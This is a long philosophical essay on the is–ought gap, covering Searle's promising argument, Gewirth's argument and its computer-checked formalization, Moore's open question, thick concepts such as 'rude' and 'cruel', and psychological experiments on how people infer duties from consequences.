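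Institutions consist of what Searle, in *Constitutive Rules*, calls constitutive rules. A speed limit regulates driving, which people could do without it, whereas the rules of chess make it possible to play chess. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Certain noises count as an English sentence, and uttering that sentence in the right context counts as a promise. Since a promise by definition creates an obligation, Searle thinks that anyone who correctly describes what Jones did has already said that he took on an obligation.

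In *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, Flew (1964) replies that a speaker can use the word "promised" in two ways. An outsider can report that Jones did what people who accept the institution call promising. This only reports a norm, and no "ought" follows from it. Someone who says without reservation that Jones promised has accepted the institution, and that acceptance licenses the "ought". Flew compares "promised" with "infidel" and "kulak", words that have factual conditions of use but also condemn the people they describe (philosophers now call such words thick concepts). You can agree that a man meets the factual conditions but refuse to condemn him. Flew adds that staying outside the institution of promising would be perverse, because tolerable social life depends on it, but not illogical.

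Searle had foreseen something like this. He notes that an anthropologist could put "according to them" in front of each line of the derivation, and would end with only a fact about the Anglo-Saxons. He says that this is a different argument, and that it doesn't show that the original, taken literally, is invalid. He also thinks critics confuse two questions. One, asked from outside the institution of promising, is whether people ought to have it. The other, asked from inside, is whether promises ought to be kept, which he considers as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, argue that Searle's position was not the disaster people sometimes claim, and that critics often misunderstand the constitutive connections at its centre.

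If Searle's comparison with triangles were right, nobody who understood the word "promise" could deny that promises create obligations. Pigden points out that William Godwin did deny it, in 1793. Godwin's view was eccentric, but he obviously knew what a promise was. He argued that whatever I promise to do is nearly always already just or unjust, so I ought to do it if it is just and not do it if it is unjust, whether or not I promised.

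Pigden also constructs a parallel derivation about a duel. In 1829 Lord Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of scheming to bring in "Popery", and would not apologize. Wellington challenged him. Under the code gentlemen followed, a valid challenge placed the other man under an obligation to apologize or fight, so we can copy Searle's argument line by line and conclude that Winchelsea ought to do one or the other. Most people now would accept this only as a conclusion about what the code required.

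Searle replies to such examples that all obligations involve some form of consent, and Winchelsea had not consented. Pigden calls this a convenient fiction. Orestes was supposed to have a duty to avenge his father, and many subjects have believed that they were born owing obedience to a king, though none of them had agreed to these duties. Consent doesn't seem to help much anyway, because even if Winchelsea had agreed to the code as a young man, we could still doubt that he ought to shoot at Wellington.

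In Pigden's view, the facts about Jones establish only that he ought to pay according to the rules of promising, just as a chess player in check ought to get out of check according to the rules of chess. To conclude that Jones morally ought to pay, we need the further premise that people morally ought to do what the rules of promising require. Pigden seems right. Almost everyone accepts that premise, which is probably why the derivation seems to work without it.

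Sikora (1975) agrees that a promise entails at least some obligation, but denies that we can establish on purely factual grounds that somebody has promised. Sikora and Pigden disagree less than they seem to. If "promised" includes a real obligation, it takes more than facts to show that Jones promised, and if it doesn't, the obligation doesn't follow. Searle therefore faces a choice much like Prior's dilemma about mixed sentences.

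Another objection doesn't depend on whether anyone endorses an institution. In *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, Tsohatzidis (2020) imagines that Tom mistakes a man for someone else and promises to find his lost wallet, but the man has never owned one. Tom has made a promise, but he can't have an obligation to find a wallet that doesn't exist. The example refutes the claim that promises always create the corresponding obligations. However, Searle could add the purely factual premise that the wallet exists, so the objection seems minor. Tsohatzidis's other objection is harder to answer. In later work Searle held that every institutional fact involves rights or obligations, and that it is an institutional fact that certain noises are an English sentence. If so, even "Jones uttered these words" is covertly normative, and the derivation doesn't start from purely factual premises.

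### Knives, sea-captains and human beings

We can judge a knife that won't cut to be a bad knife without any moral theory, because a knife is by definition a thing for cutting. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that if a watch keeps poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. He calls "watch" a functional concept, meaning that we define watches partly by their purpose.

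These inferences lead from facts to an evaluation, with the help of a definition. But "bad knife" doesn't imply that anybody ought to do anything. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but it may be the right one to give a small child. Similarly, a good thumbscrew causes a great deal of pain, and this is no reason to use it.

In Arthur Prior's example, which MacIntyre takes up, it follows from a man's being a sea-captain that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. This inference is valid, but the man can't learn from it what to do, since it would hold even if sea-captains had no duties. To derive a definite duty, we have to say what sea-captains are for, perhaps bringing ships and the people aboard safely to port. It then follows that he ought to avoid the rocks if he is to be a good captain. But the captain of a slave ship who delivers his captives on schedule also does his job well,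 though morally he ought not to be doing it.

For a moral conclusion the function has to belong to us as human beings, since we can't resign from being human as a captain can resign from his ship. The argument would go like this:

1. Human beings have a function.
2. A good human being is one who performs it well.
3. Performing it well requires honesty, courage and so on.
4. So human beings ought to be honest and courageous.

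MacIntyre thinks that people in the Aristotelian tradition could argue this way because they treated "human being" as a functional concept. They thought that being human meant filling a set of roles, such as family member, citizen, soldier or servant of God, and that each role had a purpose. Later thinkers saw people as individuals first and their roles as incidental. MacIntyre argues that after this change, moral conclusions no longer seemed to follow from facts about people, and that philosophers mistook this result of history for a timeless truth of logic.

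The usual objection is to the first premise. We know what watches are for because people make them for a purpose, but people don't agree on what human beings are for. Even those who believe that God made us for a purpose disagree about what it is. If our function comes from our social roles, it varies between societies, and some societies have had the role of slave. Biology offers an answer that doesn't depend on the society, since hearts are for pumping blood whatever anyone thinks. But natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, and few people would call someone a bad human being for having no children.

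The last step would also be a problem even if everyone agreed on a function. Suppose biologists proved that the function of human beings is to reproduce. A woman who wanted no children could accept the finding and ask why she should care. The argument needs a bridge premise, that people ought to perform their function. We didn't need that premise for watches and knives because we weren't telling them what to do.

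In the late 1950s Philippa Foot tried to derive an "ought" without relying on an agreed function. Whatever a man wants, he will probably need his hands and eyes to get it, so he has a reason to avoid injuring them. Foot argued that he needs prudence, courage and temperance for the same sort of reason. Her argument is fairly convincing for those virtues but less so for justice, since a successful thief mostly needs other people to be honest. It also makes the "ought" depend on what people want.

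### A chess move

Max Black, who nicknamed Hume's law "Hume's guillotine", published an argument in 1964 that openly relies on what a person wants. His example is a chess game between Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Botvinnik.

1. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik.
2. The only way to do it is to move the queen.
3. So Fischer should move the queen.

The premises are a fact about Fischer's mind and a fact about the position on the board. Black allowed that someone could accept both and decline to give any advice. But if you advise Fischer on how to get what he wants, you can only tell him to move the queen. A person who accepted the premises and said that Fischer should not move it would seem to have missed something.

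This "should" is about means to an end, though, not morality. By the same pattern of argument, a poisoner should use a larger dose if nothing less will kill. People draw such conclusions easily, as psychologists have found in experiments, but they don't think the poisoner does wrong by leaving the dose as it is.

It is doubtful whether the argument gets even a non-moral "should" from facts alone. Perhaps "Fischer should move the queen" only means that moving the queen is what will achieve his aim. In that case it is a descriptive statement and has crossed no gap. If it is a real recommendation, the argument needs a principle connecting people's aims with what they should do, and there are two candidates. Write w for "Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik", m for "Fischer moves the queen" and → for "if … then". Given that moving the queen is the only way to win, the principle might imply either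 of these:

w → Om

O(w → m)

According to the first formula, if Fischer wants to win, he ought to move the queen. Together with w, this yields Om, but by the same reasoning the poisoner ought to increase the dose. The second formula requires only that Fischer not combine wanting to win with failing to move the queen. He can comply by moving it or by giving up the wish to win, and the poisoner can comply by no longer wanting anyone dead. This is much easier to accept as a principle of rationality, but O(w → m) and w together don't entail Om, which is the conclusion Black needs.

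Even the first principle would need exceptions. If Fischer wants to prolong the game more than he wants to win, his desire to win doesn't settle what he should do by his own standards.

### From acting to having rights

Fischer can give up wanting to win, but he can't give up every purpose and still act. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to use this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for any purpose must accept, on pain of contradiction, that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, an agent has to reason more or less as follows:

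1. I act for purposes that I have chosen.
2. I regard those purposes as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

In the second step, "good" means only "worth pursuing by my own standards", so a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food and shelter, not being robbed or slandered, and also self-esteem, education and income. People do act, and sometimes succeed, without an education, so some of these items are better described as helpful to agents in general than as necessary for every act.

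Gewirth argues for moral rights from value judgments that agents supposedly can't avoid making, not from the mere fact that people act, and the argument stays within the agent's own point of view. Strictly, it shows at most that every rational agent must believe that all agents have these rights. Gewirth thought this was enough, but that step rests on a plausible principle that also contains an "ought", namely that a rational agent ought to do whatever it is justified in thinking it ought to do.

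Most critics attack the move from "I need freedom" to "I have a right to it". MacIntyre objects that these are different types of claim, because a right implies that other people ought not to interfere and a need doesn't. For example, two shipwrecked sailors might find a plank that will support only one of them. Each needs it to pursue any purpose he might have, but each can fight for it without thinking that the other does wrong by fighting back.

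Gewirth replies that an agent who denies having the right must think it acceptable for others to take away his freedom and well-being, although he also regards these as things he must have. But the sailor doesn't have to think this. He is strongly against losing the plank, but he makes no claim about what the other man ought or is allowed to do. Bernard Williams similarly argued that I can want other people not to interfere with me without thinking that they ought not to. The contradiction arises only if the agent judges other people's conduct in terms of "ought" and "may", and that is already normative thinking.

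Critics also question the last step. If my need gives me a reason to claim freedom for myself, by the same reasoning your need gives you a reason to claim it for yourself. But your need doesn't obviously give me a reason to respect your claim.

### The computer-checked version

A computer has checked a version of Gewirth's argument, which is unusual for an argument in ethics. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) wrote it out in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people state definitions, axioms and proofs precisely enough for software to check every step. They published it in the Archive of Formal Proofs, whose editors send submissions to referees and keep retesting the entries against the current version of Isabelle.

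In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) represent reasoning from the agent's own point of view using the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here". In that logic, a sentence can be valid because it is true whenever anyone says it, even if it is not a necessary truth, the standard example being "I am here now". They write □ᴰ for this kind of validity. For obligations, they use a logic by Carmo and Jones, in which O(φ | σ) means that φ ought to be the case given σ.

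Some of the axioms come directly from Gewirth. Agents regard the purposes they act on as good, whatever they need for a good purpose is also good, and they need freedom and well-being (FWB) for every purpose. These were not enough. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller supplied the following assumptions as well, where ◇ means "possible" and ◇ₐ means "possible as things actually stand":

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one: Agent(x) → □ᴰAgent(x).
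- If something possible is good for an agent as a matter of guaranteed truth, it ought to be the case: ◇φ → O(φ | □ᴰGood(x, φ)).
- Every agent can have freedom and well-being, and every agent can lack them: ◇FWB(x) and ◇¬FWB(x).
- Whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible: Oφ → O◇ₐφ.
- Somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ is not possible as things stand: ∃y Interferes(y, φ) ↔ ¬◇ₐφ.

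They also defined a right. An agent has a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them. The disputed passage from need to right then becomes a chain of short steps:

My freedom and well-being are guaranteed goods for me.

So I ought to have them.

So it ought to be possible for me to have them.

So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them.

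So I have a right to them.

The software found a model of the axioms, which means that they are consistent. This matters because anything follows from inconsistent axioms. The model contains two possible worlds and only one individual, so although it proves consistency, it is a weak test of a theory about what people owe each other.

The 2018 version proved that each agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger result, that each agent must say that every agent has this right. Isabelle can verify the proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

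A check like this shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions in the chosen logic. This is useful for an argument that philosophers have disputed for decades, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must now name an axiom, a definition or a feature of the logic that they reject. The check does not show that the axioms are true or that the formulas express what Gewirth meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they did not aim to defend Gewirth's theory.

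The axiom about guaranteed goods most needs defending, because it has an "ought" in its conclusion but none in its conditions. The logic allows for a case in which nothing is obligatory, and all the other assumptions can still hold there. People act for purposes and need freedom and well-being to achieve them, and "whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible" is true because nothing ought to be the case. Yet nobody has any rights, because rights here are a kind of obligation. The argument's conclusion therefore does not follow without this axiom, which is a bridge premise. It supplies the step from "is" to "ought" that critics said the word "need" could not supply.

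In *Theory GewirthArgument*, the file that contains the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this axiom as expressing the idea of "seeking the good". They call the resulting obligation instrumental, like Fischer's obligation to move his queen, and say the axiom was the weakest premise they could find that made the argument work. In the file's comments, the conclusion that I ought to pursue my own freedom and well-being comes immediately before one about an obligation directed at others. The formula can cover both because O means only that something ought to be the case, and doesn't specify who has to bring it about. But critics of Gewirth reject the step from what I ought to pursue for my own sake to what others owe me.

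The same axiom makes it easier to go from "I" to "everyone". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that this generalization uses only logic, with no universal moral principle, as Gewirth required. That is true of the generalization itself, but the axiom already applies to every agent x, so each of us accepts from the start that what is a guaranteed good for anyone else ought to be the case. An egoist would accept the axiom only for himself.

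The axiom about interference is also odd because it runs in both directions, so it implies that if a patient with an incurable disease can't have well-being, some individual must be interfering with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also needed the axiom to hold in every possible world. With a weaker form, their software could neither prove the argument nor refute it.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents the formalization as a demonstration of a wider method for testing ethical and legal theories by computer, and reports that the software helped find and fix some "(minor)" issues in Gewirth's argument. That description understates the result, because one of the missing premises was the link between goods and obligations that the argument was supposed to establish.

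Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention a practical reason for interest in the proof, András Kornai's 2014 proposal that Gewirth's principle could restrain an artificial general intelligence. Kornai argued that a machine that recognized itself and humans as agents would contradict itself if it violated their rights. In the formal version, a machine that accepted all the axioms and reasoned correctly would have to accept the conclusion. But a machine that pursued its own purposes and rejected the axiom about guaranteed goods would not contradict itself, so its designers would have to build that axiom in or get the machine to accept it some other way.

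## What moral words refer to and how that changes the question

Jones's obligation to pay may consist entirely of facts about what he said, even if nobody can derive "Jones ought to pay" from those facts. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on logic and the meanings of the words, but whether a sentence is true also depends on the world.

The standard example is water. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can know that a glass contains water and doubt that it contains H2O, and he couldn't correct this by logic alone. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, as people discovered by experiment.

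Pigden, in *Naturalism*, separates three claims that philosophers often run together as "the autonomy of ethics":

- Logical autonomy: Hume's law, taken as a claim about logic alone.
- Semantic autonomy: moral words don't mean the same as any non-moral words or phrases.
- Ontological autonomy: moral judgments, if true, owe their truth to special moral facts or properties, beyond anything we can describe in non-moral terms.

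Pigden's defence of Hume's law supports only logical autonomy. The same law holds for "hedgehog", yet hedgehogs consist of ordinary parts, and nobody thinks there must be special hedgehog facts. Logical autonomy doesn't establish semantic autonomy either, because "hedgehog" has a synonym, *Erinaceus europaeus*, and we still need the definition as a premise to get from one term to the other. Two terms can also differ in meaning but stand for the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do.

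Whether an "is" can entail an "ought" also depends on what "entails" means. In *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy and Entanglement*, Oddie (2017) counts a conclusion as entailed if it is true in every possible circumstance in which the premises are true. By this definition, "there is water in the glass" entails "there is H2O in the glass", assuming that water couldn't have been anything else. An "is" could entail an "ought" in the same way, though nobody could tell this from the sentences alone. The proofs of Hume's law concern a stricter, purely logical relation.

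### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore tried to show that goodness is a property distinct from every natural one. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". A man who wishes he were more ruthless desires to desire ruthless things, and we can sensibly ask whether those things are good. Moore thought that if we can understand this question, we must have two different notions in mind.

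A question is open, in Moore's sense, if understanding the words isn't enough to answer it. Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, gives "Are all bachelors under forty?" as an open question and "Are all bachelors unmarried?" as one that isn't. He sets out Moore's argument roughly like this:

1. For any natural property X, "Are X things good?" is an open question.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
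3. So "good" doesn't mean the same as any expression for a natural property.
4. If two predicates differ in meaning, they stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not identical with any natural property.

The argument works equally well for other moral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* gives the example "it maximizes pleasure, but is it right?"

Moore said that people who identify goodness with something else, such as pleasantness, commit the "naturalistic fallacy". The name is misleading, because he made the same charge against people who identify goodness with what God commands. Many writers now use the phrase for any step from "is" to "ought", including the step that machines take when they learn values from human choices, but Moore objected to treating goodness as identical to another property. Someone who infers that a holiday was good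 because it was pleasant and pleasant things are good doesn't commit Moore's fallacy unless he thinks that being good and being pleasant are the same property.

Premise 2 is too strong, because if synonyms were always obvious, a correct philosophical definition could never tell anyone anything new. Pigden therefore offers a weaker argument. For every natural property that philosophers have proposed so far, some competent speakers can imagine something that has it but isn't good. This is evidence, though not proof, that the meanings differ, so "good" probably has no natural synonym.

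Premise 4 has a worse problem, because "water" and "H2O" are a counterexample to it. Water is H2O, even though no one could discover this just by thinking about the words. Most philosophers now accept that Moore's argument doesn't refute every kind of naturalism, although many still use it against attempts to define moral words in natural terms.

Premise 4 also presupposes that "good" stands for a property, which not everyone accepts. Non-naturalists accept it and agree with Moore's conclusion. Naturalists accept it too, but say the property is natural. Expressivists deny that the main function of "good" is to describe anything. Error theorists say that "good" is supposed to stand for a property but that no such property exists. Each group therefore gives a different account of what happens when someone hears about the boxcar and concludes that the man should flip the switch.

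### Naturalism

Naturalists hold that someone who reaches the right moral verdict has recognized something in the facts, much as people recognized water before they knew what it was. A bridge premise such as "the right act is the one that leaves the fewest people dead" would, if true, be a discovery like "water is H2O". In *Ethical Naturalism*, Sturgeon (2006) defends the view that we can investigate ethical facts empirically, since people's characters and actions have observable effects.

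It is harder to say how the investigation would go. Scientists could find out what heat was because they could already detect it by touch, thermometer readings and melting ice. They looked for the cause of these effects and found that it was the motion of molecules. Pigden argues that we could do the same for goodness only if "good" meant something like "whatever causes certain effects".

Hume's theory of virtue has this form. He defines a virtue as a trait that an informed and disinterested spectator would approve of, then finds that the traits people do approve of are the useful or agreeable ones. But anyone who accepts the definition is a naturalist before looking at any traits. Without such a definition, we wouldn't know which effects to look for. Pigden concludes that the search for a scientific identity is either redundant or unworkable, though he allows that a clever philosopher might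 find a way around this. If he is right, goodness might still be a natural property, but we could never show which one.

Hume's definition also has problems. It implies that nothing would be good if impartial spectators disagreed about everything. It also looks circular, since approving of something seems to involve thinking it good.

Some naturalists reply that "good" needs no definition because it works like a name and refers to whatever our ancestors first applied it to. Pigden compares it with "Jonah". Nearly everything the Bible says about Jonah could be false, but his parents couldn't have been wrong about which baby was Jonah, because they chose the name. Our ancestors, however, could have been wrong about what makes things good. This seems a strong objection, since we want to be able to say that people who approved of slavery were mistaken about goodness itself.

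Critics also doubt that moral words work like "water". In a well-known thought experiment, the lakes on a planet called Twin Earth contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Most philosophers agree that XYZ isn't water. *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006) argues that treating "good" the same way has an absurd consequence. An act on another world could have everything we associate with goodness and still not be good, because the wrong natural property was responsible.

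A related objection is that people on Twin Earth who call XYZ "water" aren't disagreeing with us, whereas people who called torture "right" would be. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* argues that many naturalists are open to this objection because they treat "good" as naming a property that things have in themselves. It proposes instead that "good" works as it does in "good knife", where what makes something good depends on the kind of thing it is.

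Other naturalists think that social facts make moral judgments true. If a grocer delivers potatoes and I haven't paid for them, I owe him money because of what we did and the conventions we live under. "It was wrong of you to lie" might be true for the same kind of reason. But then an abolitionist in a society whose conventions permit slavery couldn't truly say that slavery is wrong. Pigden thinks that, on such a theory, her claim that her society's code is mistaken wouldn't even make sense.

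### Non-naturalism, expressivism and error theory

Non-naturalists think the bystander's verdict is an insight. On their view, he understands the facts about the boxcar and also sees that he ought to flip the switch, which he could not have learned from any further description. This explains why we can know every ordinary fact about a case and still wonder what to do. Oddie argues that a non-naturalist can still accept that some natural facts entail moral ones. But people's insights conflict. Some of the people Thomson asked about the tram driver thought he must turn, and others thought only that he may. If neither side has missed an ordinary fact, it is hard to see how either could check whether it is right.

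For an expressivist, the conclusion that he should flip the switch expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than a belief in a further fact. (Saying "I approve of flipping it" instead reports an attitude, and is false if I don't have it.) Allan Gibbard, a later expressivist, holds that to judge what someone ought to do is to plan what to do in that person's position. On these views, Hume's law holds simply because facts can't entail an attitude or a plan. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgments resemble commands, took the gap between "is" and "ought" as support for his view. Pigden replies that premises that don't mention hedgehogs can't entail a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs either, and that this doesn't show that sentences about hedgehogs are commands.

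Expressivists also have to explain sentences in which "ought" expresses no attitude. Someone who asserts Prior's mixed sentence about tea and New Zealanders isn't in favour of shooting anyone. But "ought" must mean the same there as it does outside an "either–or" sentence, or Prior's second argument wouldn't be valid. Expressivists have offered several solutions, but none is generally accepted.

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie agree with Moore about what moral judgments claim but deny that anything makes those claims true. The step from the boxcar to "he ought to flip the switch" is therefore always a mistake, like inferring an angry god from thunder. The view is hard to state precisely, because if "all New Zealanders ought to drink tea" is false, then "it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to drink tea" is true, and that seems to be a moral claim too. Oddie suggests that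 error theorists should say moral claims are neither true nor false, like the claim that the King of France has an even number of hairs. They could then also reject Prior's first tea argument, for much the same reason as Beall does.

### "Rude" and "cruel"

All of this assumes that we can tell descriptions from evaluations, but some words seem to be both. Since Bernard Williams's work in 1985, philosophers have called concepts like rudeness, courage and cruelty "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones like goodness and wrongness.

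Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, used "rude" to argue that a factual premise can entail an evaluation:

O: this behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect.

R: this behaviour is rude.

A man who keeps his hat on in someone else's house may cause offence by showing a lack of respect, and Foot thinks we can't then deny that he is rude. Someone who called a man rude for walking slowly up to a front door, and didn't think this offended anybody, would be misusing the word rather than expressing an unusual opinion about rudeness. But "rude" expresses disapproval, so calling someone rude is an evaluation. Foot accepts that a person might refuse to use the words "rude" and "polite" at all, but thinks that anyone who asks whether something is rude has to accept that causing offence in this way settles it.

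Foot suspected that "right" and "wrong" have similar rules. If they didn't, she argued, a rule against running round trees left-handed could be a basic moral principle, even for people who admitted it was pointless.

Her critics reply with words whose values they reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "lewd". Someone can plainly agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without agreeing that it is bad in any way. That would be inconsistent if overt sexual displays were lewd by definition and everything lewd were bad in some way. At most, they must call the dance "lewd" in a sense that doesn't condemn it, and the same should be true of "rude".

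A defender of Foot can answer that a word still applies even if we refuse to use it, since a dried plum is a prune whatever we call it. But this helps only if calling an act rude still condemns it. "Rude" seems to raise the same problem as "promised" did in Searle's derivation. If its meaning includes real condemnation, causing offence isn't enough to make an act rude. If it doesn't, calling the act rude doesn't yet evaluate it.

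It is hard even to find the factual premise for "cruel". Causing pain isn't enough, since dentists do that, and physical pain isn't necessary, since ignoring a child can be cruel. Philosophers who think description and evaluation are separable analyse "cruel" as, roughly, "bad because of the suffering it inflicts". They can accept that some acts inflict suffering without being bad, so the description alone doesn't entail the evaluation.

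John McDowell, by contrast, doubted that an outsider who couldn't imagine a community's moral outlook could learn to apply its moral words correctly to new cases. If he was right, no neutral description picks out exactly the cruel acts, and people who call an act cruel aren't adding a judgment to a separate neutral description. But we may fail to find such a description only because the pattern it must capture is complicated or varies with context. Even if "cruel" can't be split into a description and a judgment, inferring an evaluation from "he was cruel" doesn't derive it from neutral facts, because that premise isn't neutral.

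Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested how far a word can be separated from the evaluation it conveys. In their experiment, 779 English speakers read sentences in which, for example, a speaker called someone's behaviour cruel but added that she wasn't saying anything negative about it. They rated whether she contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

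| What the speaker said and then took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Behaviour was cruel | 8.05 |
| Behaviour was rude | 7.65 |
| Behaviour was courageous | 5.38 |
| Behaviour was honest | 5.12 |
| Strict entailments, such as that a couch is furniture | 7.33 |
| Mere suggestions, such as that "some" means "not all" | 3.04 |

This suggests that "cruel" and "rude" carry their evaluation as part of their meaning, or nearly so. Willemsen and Reuter warn that participants may partly have been penalizing a speaker for insulting someone and then taking it back. The result also doesn't settle whether "cruel" has two separable parts. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) proposes that positive words also have a neutral use, in which a speaker can call someone friendly without praising them.

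### What would count as a machine making the step

A machine that reads about the boxcar and prints "he should flip the switch" has produced the right kind of sentence. But Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says a machine has an ethics of its own only if it derives the moral principles it should follow, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu says that current language models fail the first condition because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token. That seems too quick, since knowing that a system predicts text isn't enough to know what it can work out by doing so.

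Lu compares Deep Blue, a chess computer that relied on human-designed evaluations of positions, with AlphaGo, which found Go strategies that professionals then studied. The comparison is helpful, but people can test a new Go strategy by seeing whether it wins games, and there is no agreed equivalent test for a new moral principle.

A naturalist would want to know whether the machine tracks the property that "good" refers to. If goodness is what informed and impartial people would approve of, a machine that predicted their approval well would be detecting goodness, much as a sensor detects water. If goodness is something else, even a perfect predictor of human verdicts would be wrong whenever those verdicts were wrong.

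On a non-naturalist view, the machine has to recognize that the man ought to flip the switch. If it learned its verdicts from us, the fact that they match ours is weak evidence that it does. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt them whether or not its designers wanted it to. This assumes that an agent who knows what is right will be moved to do it, but Hume denied that reason alone can move anyone to act.

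An expressivist would look at what the machine does. If it recommends flipping the switch in conversation but doesn't flip one it controls, its recommendation probably didn't express a plan. Whether a machine can have the relevant attitudes is disputed, but it may not need feelings to have them. Lu points to Michael Bratman's account, which describes intentions as plans that organize action and doesn't mention experience.

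According to an error theorist, a machine that concludes the man ought to flip the switch makes the same mistake we do. It could avoid the mistake by reporting only that most people think he ought to, but then it would be describing people's opinions without judging what he ought to do.

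## How people infer duties from the consequences of actions

Sue is packing for a safari and worries about malaria. If she takes malaria-prevention pills, she will be less likely to catch it. People who read this tend to conclude that she should take the pills, although nothing they have read contains the word "should". If they also learn that the pills contain only sugar, they no longer draw that conclusion.

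In *Deontic introduction*, Elqayam, Thompson and colleagues (2015) proposed a theory of how people infer duties from the consequences of actions, an inference that psychologists of reasoning had barely studied. They called the inference deontic introduction because its conclusion introduces a deontic word, such as "should", "must" or "may", that the premises lack. The theory describes how people reach the conclusion and doesn't address whether they are right to.

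### From an outcome to a "should"

The inference starts from what psychologists call a utility conditional, an "if … then" sentence in which the action, the outcome or both matter to somebody. People draw conclusions from such sentences that don't follow logically. For example, when someone says "If I eat oysters, I become very sick", listeners infer that the speaker probably won't eat oysters. *A theory of utility conditionals* (Bonnefon, 2009) explains these conclusions by "folk axioms", assumptions people make about how others decide, such as that others avoid what harms them. The theory is mainly about predicting what people will do or think. Elqayam and colleagues applied the idea to what people should do.

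In their model, the reader judges whether the outcome in the conditional is good and whether the action causes it. The reader then transfers the outcome's value to the action ("valence transference") and infers that somebody should do it ("deontic bridging").

| Step | Sue | The tram driver |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If Sue takes the pills, she will be in less danger of malaria | If he turns the tram, he will save the five |
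| Value of the outcome | Less danger of malaria is good | Saving the five is good |
| Cause | Taking the pills will reduce the danger | Turning the tram will save them |
| Value of the action | Taking the pills is good | Turning the tram is good |
| Norm | Sue should take the pills | He may turn it, or ought to |

People make most of these steps without noticing. The conclusion is defeasible, and the model predicts that any news that breaks one of the links will defeat it. The news that the pills are fake breaks the causal link. Being in less danger of malaria is still good, but swallowing sugar doesn't reduce the danger, so the value of that outcome doesn't make taking the pills good.

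### Testing the links

In 2015 Elqayam and colleagues reported five experiments in which participants read conditionals such as "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam" and rated how strongly conclusions such as "Lisa should buy the booklet" followed. The outcomes were beneficial, harmful or neutral. Beneficial outcomes favoured "should" and harmful ones favoured "should not". The stronger the causal link between the action and the outcome, the more strongly people thought the conclusion followed.

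Three of the experiments also added premises meant to break particular links in the inference. *How and why we reason from is to ought* (Evans and Elqayam, 2018) gives the example of Tom, whose anniversary dinner will taste better if he uses olive oil from a certain Italian town. People are less inclined to conclude that he should use it if the oil has expired (which breaks the causal link), if it will give him an allergic reaction (which stops the action from seeming good), or if its producers use farming methods that harm the environment (which suggests an opposing norm).

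This is good evidence that people consider causes, outcomes and competing norms, but weaker evidence for the sequence of steps. Someone who simply weighed the benefits and drawbacks of using the oil, without first having the separate thought that using it is good, would also lose interest in it on hearing that it was stale or would make Tom ill.

Separate evidence supports the causal step. In *The Causal Structure of Utility Conditionals*, Bonnefon and Sloman (2013) used sentences that people can read in two ways, such as "If he buys this house, then he is rich." Buying the house might make him rich, because he can resell it for twice the price, or it might show that he is already rich, because the house costs a fortune. Being rich is equally attractive in both cases, but it gives him a reason to buy only in the first.

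Bonnefon and Sloman asked 41 students in Toulouse whether the person would take the action, on a scale from −5 to +5. They scored the answers so that higher numbers meant a stronger inference from the value of the outcome. The average was 2.5 for the causal reading and 0.9 for the other, a large difference (d = 0.94, or nearly one standard deviation). A second experiment, with 38 students and more uniform wording, gave averages of 2.3 and 1.0.

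Two further experiments asked about "should". In one, 40 students read that if she buys a house, then he is rich, and judged whether he thinks she should buy it. Their ratings averaged 2.9 with a causal link and 1.7 without one (d = 0.55). In the other, with 53 people online, the averages were 3.7 and 2.8 (d = 0.53), and both fell to about zero when the outcome was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, such as having "different prospects". Bonnefon and Sloman write that the inferences disappear without a causal link, but in their data the inferences only get weaker. The experiments support the part of the model that deals with causes and outcomes. But "he thinks she should buy a house" describes a man's opinion, so they don't test whether the participants themselves drew a normative conclusion.

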